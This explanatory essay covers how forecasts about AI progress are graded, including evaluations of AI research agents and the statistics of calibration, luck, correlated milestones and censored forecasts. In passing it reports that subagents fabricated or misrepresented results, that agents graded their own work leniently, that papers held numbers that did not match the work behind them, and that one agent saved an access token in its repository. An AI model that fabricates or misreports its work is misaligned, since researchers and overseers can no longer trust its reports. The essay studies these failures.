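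One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other, from the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. These models get worse without warning when new data differ from the examples they started with. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off only when such a change hurt accuracy.

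Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question through OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and keep working for days). Each agent had its own computer, web access, $3,000 of credit for calls to Anthropic's models, and further credit for renting graphics processors. It could delegate tasks to subagents and get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

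The team stepped in three times. It fixed a bug in OpenClaw that kept crashing the sessions. The team also extended the deadline from five days to six after the agents handed in drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated "weak reject", and it asked for a rewrite because the prose was impossible to follow. The extension and the rewrite could only have helped the agents, so they probably did not lower the grades.

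The authors then filled in a review form like the one NeurIPS uses, with written comments and these scores:

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

The written reviews explain the scores. The Personas agent studied five traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", which reviewer David Africa thought it had simply picked by hand. It trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which Africa called potentially circular. The TabPFN agent tried several warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example'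 fallacy". He also thought the alarm the agent recommended instead repeated earlier researchers' work.

But the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced typeset papers. Both reviewers noticed that their own early ideas resembled the agents' first ideas. Africa was surprised by one result, that a model could learn the style of a misbehaving AI without starting to misbehave.

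Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five causes of failure:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, and dropped good hypotheses after tests on small or artificial datasets.
- They answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment.
- They never abandoned a failing project and started again. The TabPFN agent had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never found another.
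- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their credit.
- They forgot instructions as the days passed. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

The human authors had months and far more computing power, which may make the comparison unfair. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left money unspent, and that the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments, not their number. This reply is good for Claude Opus 4.8 but weaker for the next model they tried. To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, they reran the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it began to test its best candidate on a larger scale. It found a real dataset with the right kind of change,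 which the earlier agent had barely used, but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

The rerun provides some evidence about the causes of failure, but Kirgis and colleagues report no author's score for it. They also did not send the authors the papers from two pilot runs, which used Claude Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode, because they thought the results were too poor. So five runs produced two graded outcomes. Omitting the other three probably makes the agents look better than they were. A dataset built this way should state in advance how it will choose which runs to grade.

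### Twelve forecasts of the verdict

The twelve coauthors whose median forecast of a "weak accept" or better was 30% work on AI research, evaluation or policy. The same survey asked for the probability that the agent's paper would pass a moderate bar, by answering the question in a novel and defensible way or impressing the reviewer, without becoming an acceptable paper. The median answer was 60%. Answers to both questions varied widely:

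| Probability of a weak accept or better | Respondents | Probability of passing the moderate bar | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 2 | 30% or less | 3 |
| 20–30% | 5 | 50–60% | 5 |
| 40–60% | 4 | 70–80% | 3 |
| 95% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The respondents' average Brier score for their forecasts of a weak accept was between 0.15 and 0.23, worse than the median forecast's 0.09. It can't be calculated exactly because the published bands don't give every individual forecast. The person who said 95% accounts for about a third to a half of the average.

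Because the authors rejected both papers, the scores rank respondents purely by pessimism. The two who said 10% or less scored best, and they may have understood the agents' weaknesses or may doubt every claim about AI. Even a mixed result would not have separated these explanations, because respondents saw full details of the scaffold but not the research questions, and each gave one probability for both papers. No respondent could have earned credit for knowing which paper would be accepted.

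Africa and his colleague Konstantinos Voudouris were exceptions to the rule about not seeing the questions. They answered the survey, although they were coauthors of the Personas study and had helped set up its evaluation. They also reviewed the agent's paper, so they graded an outcome they had forecast. The paper was bad enough that this probably didn't matter, but it could in a close case. A close case would have caused another difficulty, because the review form has no "weak accept". The nearest option is a 4, "borderline accept".

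The forecasts for the moderate bar are harder to score because Kirgis and colleagues don't say whether the agents passed it. They report that the agents did not substantively answer the research questions, which suggests that the agents failed. But they also report that both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found some minor results relevant, and "impresses the reviewer" was one way to pass. The median forecast has a squared error of 0.16 if the agents passed and 0.36 if they failed. For the respondent who said 100%, the squared error is 0 if the agents passed and 1, the maximum, if they failed.

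The survey also asked how the agents would behave:

| Behaviour | Respondents who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| Reviews its own work less critically than the human reviewers | 6 of 12 | Yes; its final reviewer mostly said "weak reject" |
| Gets stuck in a loop of errors it cannot fix | 9 of 11 | No; the agents fixed everything except the OpenClaw bug |
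| Selects or manipulates results to look better | 7 of 11 | The team found no significant case in the logs |
| Formats the paper in an obviously wrong way | 7 of 11 | Both papers broke the nine-page limit |
| Fabricates or hallucinates results | 6 of 11 | Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught each one |
| Takes a catastrophic action | 2 of 11 | None reported, though one agent saved an access token in its code repository |

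The respondents were too pessimistic about engineering and mostly right about judgement. Seven of the twelve had said that if the paper failed, the cause would be a lack of creativity and judgement, which is close to what the team concluded. This is more informative than the 30%, because a general sceptic would have expected failure everywhere. But the respondents ticked boxes instead of giving probabilities, so someone who thought a loop of errors was 55% likely ticked the same box as someone who was certain of it, and nobody can calculate a Brier score.

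Some of the behaviours are also open to interpretation. The question about made-up results covered anything produced during a run, so the five cases from subagents count as a yes even though none reached a final paper. The team found no sign in the logs that the agents had chosen results to look good, and the agents kept replacing attractive claims with negative findings. Yet Africa wrote in a review that the results seem "clearly a result of post hoc choices".

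Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Each repetition could include another survey, and a series of these surveys would start to look like a calibration dataset. The series will grow slowly, though, because each evaluation needs an unpublished paper, authors willing to spend days on a review, and somebody to read the logs, which took the team over a hundred hours for this study.

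### Reviewers who don't know which papers are an AI's

The authors in a shadow evaluation know that they are grading an AI's work, but conference reviewers can grade such work without knowing it. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that thinks of an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. With the organisers' prior agreement, they submitted three papers by its second version, AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were written by an AI but not which ones.

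One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first paper, but Lu and colleagues had decided in advance to withdraw all three whatever the verdict.

The workshop's standard for acceptance was fairly low. It accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three papers of typical quality would have produced about two acceptances. The workshop was also looking for ideas that had not worked, and the accepted paper reported a negative result. When Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves, they thought only one was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

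They also chose the most promising outputs at each stage before submitting anything. They argue that without this filtering, the system would have written the same papers along with others, at greater total cost. That is true, and it supports their claim that the system can write such a paper. But it doesn't show how often the system does so, which a forecaster would need to know to predict how the next submission will fare. To their credit, they submitted to only one venue, so they were not reporting the single success from a long series of attempts.

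An AI system called Zochi appears to have passed a harder test, acceptance into the main proceedings of ACL, a major conference on language technology. Its developer, Intology, announced the acceptance in May 2025. Zochi's paper described a way to get language models to break their rules over the course of a conversation. According to Kirgis and colleagues, humans helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

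Suppose someone in early 2025 had forecast when an AI would write a paper good enough for a leading conference. A grader who counts Zochi's paper would say this happened within months, while one who relies on the shadow evaluations would say it had not happened by August 2026. The verdicts are compatible because they concern different abilities. Zochi's acceptance suggests that an AI with some human help has written such a paper at least once. The shadow evaluations test whether an agent can do so on demand, on a question somebody else chose, and they count every paper that the authors graded. Timelines that depend on automated research require something closer to the second ability, since a company can't hand its research over to a system that succeeds once in an unknown number of attempts.

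Peer review is a noisy way to grade even human papers, but it has a large advantage over shadow evaluations as a source of outcomes because conferences produce thousands of verdicts on a fixed schedule. A forecaster could give a probability of acceptance for each AI-written submission before the reviews came in. Neither of these tests seems to have included such a forecast.

### Many scientists, a few minutes each

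Another way to get more grades is to ask for less work per grade. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the researchers behind 121,640 recent preprints to rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. For each paper, a model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background, leaving out the researchers' hypotheses. Other models, 26 in all, then proposed hypotheses. Each researcher rated up to five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt them.

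The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. The scientists spent 15 minutes each on average, or about four minutes per idea, for a total of roughly 1,700 hours. A panel of shadow evaluators could not cover that many cases.

There are many ratings, but they are of limited use for AI timelines. They come from biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, because Bao and colleagues excluded arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers. More importantly, the scientists rated ideas, not finished research. Rating only the ideas would have missed the agents' failure in the shadow evaluations, where the reviewers thought the initial ideas were reasonable but the agents failed later, when the first experiments went badly.

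The authors also preferred ideas that resembled their own. They rated these ideas less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. If authors in shadow evaluations have the same preference, an agent with an unfamiliar approach may get a lower grade than it deserves.

In one of the four ratings, scientists judged how probable a hypothesis is, which is a prediction that an experiment could test. Bao and colleagues collected these predictions but not the experimental results. Running even a few hundred of the experiments would give the scientists a calibration record for AI-generated hypotheses, but it would measure their skill at judging biology or medicine, not at predicting AI.

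Bao and colleagues also asked three AI models to give ratings on the same scale as the scientists. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the human ratings on any dimension, largely because the models scored nearly everything slightly above the middle. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better. When the same scientist had given two biology ideas different novelty ratings, it picked the higher-rated one 69% of the time.

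### An AI judge with a scientist's checklist

An AI judge may do better if experts first tell it exactly what to look for. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished research directions that followed from their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results become useless.

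For each direction, the scientists also stated the conditions that a successful paper would have to meet. An AI model turned these into a detailed checklist, or rubric, which the scientists corrected. Nine AI agents then wrote a paper on each direction, with no time limit and up to five rounds of further work. They could see all the conditions in advance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded the resulting 135 papers, along with their code and logs, at three gates:

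| Gate | What a paper needs | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Claims and numbers that match the recorded work | 21 of 135 |
| Completeness | All the required files and records | 1 of 135 |
| Sufficiency | Results that meet the scientist's conditions for success | 0 of 135 |

No paper passed all three gates. The test is very strict, because failing a single checklist item fails the gate. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items, four of the 15 papers written by GPT-6 Astra passed the sufficiency gate. A forecast about this benchmark would therefore have to specify the pass mark to be useful.

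The agents behaved similarly to those Kirgis and colleagues had observed, even though some of the models were much newer. Lee and colleagues examined 64 runs by hand. In 58 of them the agent checked its own work too leniently, and in 34 it noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying again.

The two studies' findings on honesty seem to conflict. Kirgis and colleagues found no deceptive results in the two papers by Claude Opus 4.8, while all 15 of the same model's papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity gate. The scaffolds and tasks were different, and the main agent in the shadow evaluations had instructions to double-check what its subagents reported. The standards also differed. Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to make a paper seem better than it was, while the integrity gate also catches careless mismatches between a paper and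 its code.

Carelessness seems to explain many of the failures. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. They also regraded 30 papers with an AI judge from a different company, and twice as many passed, so the count of 114 failures depends partly on the use of GPT-6 Astra as the judge.

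Lee and colleagues checked their judge against the scientists by giving them three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own papers and asking what was wrong with them. The judge's assessments matched all 41 of the scientists' points about whether a paper had achieved its goal, about 80% of their points about major weaknesses that its checklist covered, and about 69% of their points about overall scientific quality. This is good evidence that the judge detects the faults that experts notice, but much weaker evidence that it would identify a good paper, because the comparison used the experts' criticisms and no paper in the benchmark met the full standard.

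Lee and colleagues report no forecasts of their results. Forecasts of the overall verdict could not have shown any discrimination, because every answer was no. Yearly forecasts of AGI have the same defect. The integrity gate would have been a better target. GPT-6 Astra passed it with 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four, while the other six agents never passed. Predicting that pattern would have shown knowledge of the agents. The tasks and the grading code are public, so forecasters could try to predict how often the next model passes the gate.

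The methods differ most in how much expert time they need for each grade:

| Method | What is graded | Who grades it | Time and money | Forecasts beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluation (Kirgis and colleagues) | Two papers on set questions | Authors of the human papers | Up to $3,000 of model credit per paper, plus days for each review | Twelve people |
| AI Scientist-v2 (Lu and colleagues) | Three workshop papers | Conference reviewers, blind | Several hours to more than 15 hours of computing per paper, plus ordinary reviews | None reported |
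| Zochi (Intology) | One conference paper | Conference reviewers, blind | Ordinary reviews, plus human help with the paper | None reported |
| Ratings of ideas (Bao and colleagues) | Hypotheses, with no experiments | Authors of the source papers | About 15 minutes per scientist | None reported |
| *Into the Unknown* (Lee and colleagues) | 135 papers with code and logs | GPT-6 Astra, using scientists' conditions | 1,943 hours to produce the papers, 63 to grade them | None reported |

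### When the outcome is a measurement

All of these outcomes depend on a judgement of quality. For some questions about AI and research work, the outcome can be measured instead. METR did this in a 2025 randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

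METR collected forecasts first. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, while experts in economics predicted a reduction of 39% and experts in machine learning 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The trial tested the tools of early 2025 on programming, so it is no guide to how much today's agents speed up research. As a calibration record, however, it has an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work, which the shadow evaluations lack.

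After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. If METR had used that opinion as the outcome, the programmers' forecast of 24% would have looked nearly correct.

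## How many resolved forecasts are needed, and which are missing?

In the shadow evaluations, the authors rejected both papers they graded. If the agent has a fixed probability p of earning a weak accept and the two verdicts were independent, the probability of two rejections is (1 − p)², which drops to 5% when p is about 78%. We can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent's success rate is below 78%. An agent that writes an acceptable paper three times out of four would still get two rejections about 6% of the time.

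The rejections are also evidence about the people who forecast them. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an outcome was under one forecast than under another. Someone who said 10% gave two rejections a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Someone who said 30%, the median answer in the survey of twelve coauthors, gave them 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The ratio is 1.65. A reader who had thought these two forecasters equally likely to be right should now put about 62% on the one who said 10%, a small increase from 50%.

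| Forecast of a weak accept | Probability of two rejections | Likelihood ratio relative to a 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.65 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.31 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

Two outcomes are too few to rank moderate forecasts, though they can discredit an extreme one. Eleven of the twelve people whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed gave 60% or less, and the two rejections are only about five times as likely even under a 10% forecast as under a 60% one. The twelfth person said 95%, and the rejections are 196 times as likely under a 30% forecast as under that one. If the two papers were certain to be accepted or rejected together, that ratio would still be 14.

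A forecast of 0% or 100% is the riskiest kind, because a single contrary outcome makes its likelihood zero, and no later success can raise it. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such forecasts "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (MacKay, 2025, *Who has the best probabilities?*).

More papers would help distinguish a 10% forecast from a 30% one, but slowly. If the authors rejected every paper, it would take 12 in total for the evidence to favour 10% by 20 to 1, a common threshold for strong evidence. But if the true acceptance rate is 10%, the authors would occasionally accept a paper, and each acceptance divides the ratio by three, which cancels more than four rejections. Reaching 20 to 1 would then take about 26 papers on average. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two, because an in-depth review takes an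 expert days.

### Checking a claimed 70%

Checking calibration requires even more resolved forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to many events, but only 60% of such events happen. How many must resolve before anyone can expect to notice the difference?

The usual approach is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. That means a calibrated forecaster has a 5% chance of failing the test, and this overconfident one has an 80% chance of failing it. The calculation has three steps:

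1. If the forecaster is calibrated, the share of n events that happen has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n) = 0.458/√n. The forecaster fails if the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 70%, so the lower cutoff is 0.70 − 0.898/√n.
2. If the true rate is 60%, the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) = 0.490/√n. For the share to fall below the cutoff 80% of the time, the cutoff must be 0.84 standard deviations above 60%, at 0.60 + 0.412/√n.
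3. Setting the two expressions equal gives 0.10 = 1.310/√n. So √n is 13.1 and n is about 170.

The number of resolved forecasts needed depends mostly on the size of the error to be detected. When forecasts claim a 70% probability, about 20 are enough to detect a true rate of 40%, but detecting a true rate of 65% takes nearly 700.

All of these forecasts have to be at or near 70%. Dillon's set of Metaculus milestones had 41 questions in total, across all levels of probability. Even if the crowd had given 70% to all 41 and the true rate had been 60%, the test would have caught the error less than a third of the time, so passing a calibration test on a set of that size is weak evidence that a forecaster is well calibrated.

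### Luck in a ranking of forecasters

People usually want to know which of several forecasters to trust, and luck has a surprisingly large effect on that comparison too. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, considers a case where every event has a true probability of 50%. One forecaster knows this and another is always 10 percentage points off. On average, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by only 0.1² = 0.01, but on a single question chance moves the gap between them by about 0.1, ten times as much. Over N questions, the effect of chance on the average gap shrinks by a factor of √N, so it takes 100 questions to reduce it to 0.01. Even then, the worse forecaster gets the better score 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, this falls to 2%.

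Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, so MacKay also gives a rule that doesn't require them. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ (as a root mean square), the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores is less than δ/√N. For two people who typically differ by 10 percentage points over 100 questions, that limit is 0.01, and their average scores should differ by about twice that, 0.02, before anyone concludes that one is better. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 and concluded he had probably been lucky.

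In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the forecasts for 32 milestones had a Brier score 0.027 better than a constant forecast of 31%, before Levermore revised his verdicts. The rounded forecasts differed from 31% by about 23 percentage points in root-mean-square terms, so by the rule, the standard deviation of this lead could be as high as 0.23/√32, or 0.04. The lead was well within the range of luck even before the Scrabble verdict removed most of it.

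Picking the best forecaster from a large group is harder than picking the better of two. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions. When two forecasters with typical errors of 10 and 15 points competed, the better one won 78% of the time. When 300 competed, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

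This is because the most accurate contestants all give nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score, so they effectively compete as one contestant. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and among a few hundred of them, someone's errors will happen to shift their forecasts toward the actual outcomes. When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, the winners came more often from the better forecasters, though less reliably than one might guess.

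*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) analyzes a contest in which 57 participants forecast 64 matches. It estimates that if the winner's forecasts had been exactly the true probabilities, she would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of finishing first. The person in third place would have needed about 1,024. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that when 200 forecasters answer ten questions, the top three may owe their rank as much to luck as to skill. The AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 had 421 respondents and ten resolved questions.

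Aldous's simulation assumes that contestants' errors are independent. This is badly wrong for AI, as he recognises in general terms, because real contestants read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. When AI progresses faster than most of them expected, everyone who leaned toward fast progress rises in the ranking at once, whatever their reasons.

### One surprise, many milestones

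AI milestones share causes, so their outcomes are not the separate pieces of evidence that the calculations so far assume. A better way to train language models would bring forward milestones in programming, translation and essay writing together, and a shortage of chips would delay all three. A forecaster who didn't foresee the new training method would be wrong about every milestone it affected because of a single mistake.

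Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as a set of related ones. If r is the correlation between any two outcomes, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. The effective sample size is therefore:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, Dillon's 41 questions count as 41/9, or about 4.6. The next table gives the effective sample size for other sets.

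| Number of outcomes | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 41 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The bottom rows are discouraging because the effective number of forecasts never exceeds 1/r, however many questions one adds. When r is 0.2, that limit is 5. Matching 170 independent forecasts would require r to be below about 0.006. Another hundred milestones from the same two years would barely help in judging whether a forecaster expects the right overall pace. Milestones from other periods would help much more, because different surprises affect them.

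Dillon found that the Metaculus crowd expected about six more developments than occurred. If the questions were independent, the number of developments would have a standard deviation of about three for a calibrated crowd. With a correlation of r = 0.2 between questions, it would be about nine, so a shortfall of six would be ordinary and not evidence of bias.

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, since the resolved sets are too small to measure r well. Still, some evidence suggests that errors come in groups. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of AI forecasts in which people had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers on various topics. A lasting bias could produce this pattern, but so could a single surprise that moved every benchmark. Forecasts from one period aren't enough to tell which, and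 only a lasting bias would justify correcting the next forecast.

Correlation is less of a problem for measuring discrimination. If a general surprise brings every milestone forward by a year, their order stays the same, and a forecaster who predicted that order still deserves credit. Small sets of AI forecasts are therefore somewhat better for identifying who knows which milestones are easier than who knows how fast the field is moving, although timeline forecasts depend mostly on knowing the field's speed.

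Repeated runs raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Kirgis and colleagues did five runs, but on only two research questions. Runs on the same question share its difficulty and usually its reviewer, so their verdicts can be correlated. If a future study graded ten papers, five on each of two questions, and verdicts on the same question had a correlation of 0.8, the ten verdicts would provide as much information as 10/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 2.4, independent ones. Ten papers on ten unrelated questions would provide ten independent verdicts for the same amount of computing.

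Adding forecasters helps even less. With 421 respondents, the AI Digest could measure quite precisely what such people believed about 2025, but it could check those beliefs against only ten outcomes. Having 40,000 respondents would not have increased that number.

### A test by simulation

One way to test a whole set of milestone forecasts is to simulate how many milestones should have arrived. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 survey report by Zhang and colleagues, did this for the 2016 survey and its own 2019 survey. Each respondent had given three points on a curve, such as the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points, combined the curves, and read off each milestone's probability of arriving by 1 January 2022. They then used these probabilities to randomly simulate which milestones arrived,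 repeating this 10,000 times and counting the arrivals each time.

| Survey | Average number of arrivals in the draws | Range containing 95% of draws | Actual arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

Both actual counts are inside the range, so Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between forecast and outcome. The p-values they report, 0.95 and 0.84, are the shares of draws with at least as many arrivals as actually happened. These high values are not strong support for the forecasters, because the p-values would be small only if too many milestones had arrived, and the worry here is that too few did. For the 2016 survey, a p-value of 0.95 means that only about 5% of draws had fewer than two arrivals, so the actual count was near the low end of the forecast range.

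The simulation draws each milestone independently. If outcomes are in fact correlated, the average number of arrivals stays the same, but the range is wider. For example, if 20 milestones each have a 20% chance of arriving, the expected number of arrivals is four. The standard deviation is 1.8 if the outcomes are independent and 3.9 if each pair has a correlation of 0.2. In one standard model with that correlation, the chance that none arrive is about 20%, compared with 1% under independence.

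A single piece of bad luck can therefore make a forecaster fail a test that assumes independence. Widening the range to allow for this lets almost any count pass, including counts that a badly biased forecaster would produce. It would still be more honest to draw one pace of progress for the whole field in each simulation, and then draw the individual milestones given that pace.

### Forecasts that haven't come due

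More resolved forecasts reduce the effect of luck, at least when their outcomes are not too closely related. But if forecasts are missing for reasons connected with how they turned out, a larger collection only makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

The most common omission is the censored forecast, which predicts an arrival date for an event that has not happened by the time of scoring. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 milestones a median arrival time of five years, and arrival times are exponential, meaning that a milestone that hasn't arrived is as likely to arrive next month as it was in the first month. Each milestone then has a probability of 1 − 2^(−2/5), or 24%, of arriving within two years.

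After two years, about 24 of the milestones will have arrived. They will have taken a little under a year on average, and all of them will have arrived well before the five-year median. Scoring only these milestones makes the forecasts look far too late, even though there is nothing wrong with the forecasts.

This has happened with real forecasts. Zhang and colleagues report that the 2016 researchers' median date for AI beating humans at a set of Atari games was late 2033, and an AI system did so in 2020. Their median for beating top poker players was mid-2021, and that happened in 2019. Someone who looked only at these two milestones would conclude that the researchers had greatly underestimated the pace of progress. But in the simulation, the same researchers expected about four milestones by 2022 and only two occurred, which suggests that, if anything, they overestimated the pace.

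Medical statisticians meet this problem whenever a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and their solution works for forecasts. It is a survival likelihood, which uses every event, arrived or not:

L = ∏ f(tᵢ) × ∏ S(cⱼ)

For each event i that has arrived, f(tᵢ) is the probability density the forecaster gave to its actual arrival time. For each event j still pending after a wait of cⱼ, S(cⱼ) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event taking longer than that. The product of all these terms, L, is the likelihood of the whole record under the forecaster's predictions, and dividing one forecaster's L by another's gives a likelihood ratio.

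If arrival times are exponential, the rate that maximizes L is the number of arrivals divided by the total time spent waiting, and the median is 0.693 divided by that rate. In the example, the 24 arrivals account for about 23 years of waiting, and the 76 pending milestones account for two years each, or 152 years. The estimated rate is 24/175 per year, which gives a median of 5.1 years, almost exactly right. Leaving out the pending milestones would give a median of eight months.

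Counting the pending milestones can also reverse a comparison between forecasters. Suppose a rival had given a median of two years. The rival would win easily if we scored only the 24 arrivals. But the rival gave each pending milestone a 50% chance of taking more than two years, while the sound forecaster gave it 76%. Each pending milestone therefore favours the sound forecaster by about 1.5 to 1, and together the 76 easily outweigh the arrivals.

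Zhang and colleagues point out another advantage of using whole curves instead of deadlines. If an event happens a week after the deadline, a yes-or-no score counts a confident forecast of "by July" as wrong, although it was nearly right. A curve also gives a probability to the following week.

The method also gets a little information from AGI forecasts. If one forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and another gave it 10%, the fact that it didn't arrive favors the second by a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8. This is weak evidence, and until AGI arrives it can only count against people who expected it sooner.

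A survival likelihood requires a full distribution, which many public forecasters never provide. It also requires that milestones marked "pending" haven't been reached, which is doubtful for some of the older ones. Zhang and colleagues thought in 2022 that AI might already be able to write a good history essay or read a passage aloud like a voice actor, but they knew of nobody who had run the specific tests. Their count of two arrivals may therefore be too low.

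### Forecasts that drop out of the record

Some questions never resolve. The AI Digest's question about OpenAI's persuasion risk level, for example, was cancelled when OpenAI dropped the category. If cancellation is unrelated to the answer, the only loss is one data point. But a company may be more likely to change a threshold that its models are about to cross, which would bias the score. One remedy is to calculate the score under each possible answer. The other three risk-level forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26. If the median forecast for persuasion had been 25%, for example, including that question would have changed the score to 0.21 or 0.33, depending on the answer. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so with this few questions, a single cancellation can determine whether the forecasters did better or worse than chance.

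Forecasters also create gaps by choosing which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* notes that people can improve their average score by picking easier questions. A platform could require everyone to answer every question, or it could assume that anyone who skips a question agrees with the community median, though the second option doesn't reward those who forecast first and help form the median.

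Unreported rejections are especially harmful to the record of AI-written research. Papers cost little to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. A system with a 10% chance of acceptance per paper has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance in 20 submissions.

An announced success is weaker evidence of an AI system's ability if the developer selected it from many attempts. If a developer submits one paper, acceptance is three times as likely for a system with a 30% success rate as for one with a 10% rate. If the developer submits 20 papers and reports only that at least one was accepted, the ratio falls to 1.14, because either system would very likely have had at least one acceptance. Hiding from reviewers which papers an AI wrote doesn't prevent this selection, because the developer decides what to announce after the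 reviews are finished.

The most extreme collections include only failures. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. Six are by Elon Musk, and some of the statements overlap. The list is useful for looking up what a person promised, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI predictions fail, because it excludes those that came true and the 44 misses could have come from 50 predictions or 5,000.

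We also can't tell from the list whether people are too optimistic about AI. Only two of the 44 forecasts were too pessimistic, but this mostly follows from the rule for inclusion, since a forecast like "by 2020" can soon miss its deadline and one like "not in my lifetime" has no deadline to miss for a long time. The list also includes an explicitly probabilistic forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, but grades only the early dates he thought plausible. If someone gives an early date a small probability, that date will usually pass without the event, which doesn't make the forecast wrong. Keenable acknowledges that several entries are open to interpretation, but even with stricter grading, the list would have no successful forecasts to compare with the failures.

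### Before any outcomes arrive

Some errors can be found before any forecast resolves, because forecasts can contradict one another. In the surveys that Zhang and colleagues analysed, some researchers estimated the probability of human-level AI within a given number of years, while others estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Both formats should give the same probability curve, but the researchers who estimated years gave noticeably earlier dates in both 2016 and 2019. Since the two groups were similar, the answers from at least one must be off, though nobody can yet tell which. The 2019 result would not survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons, but finding the same effect twice makes chance an unlikely explanation.

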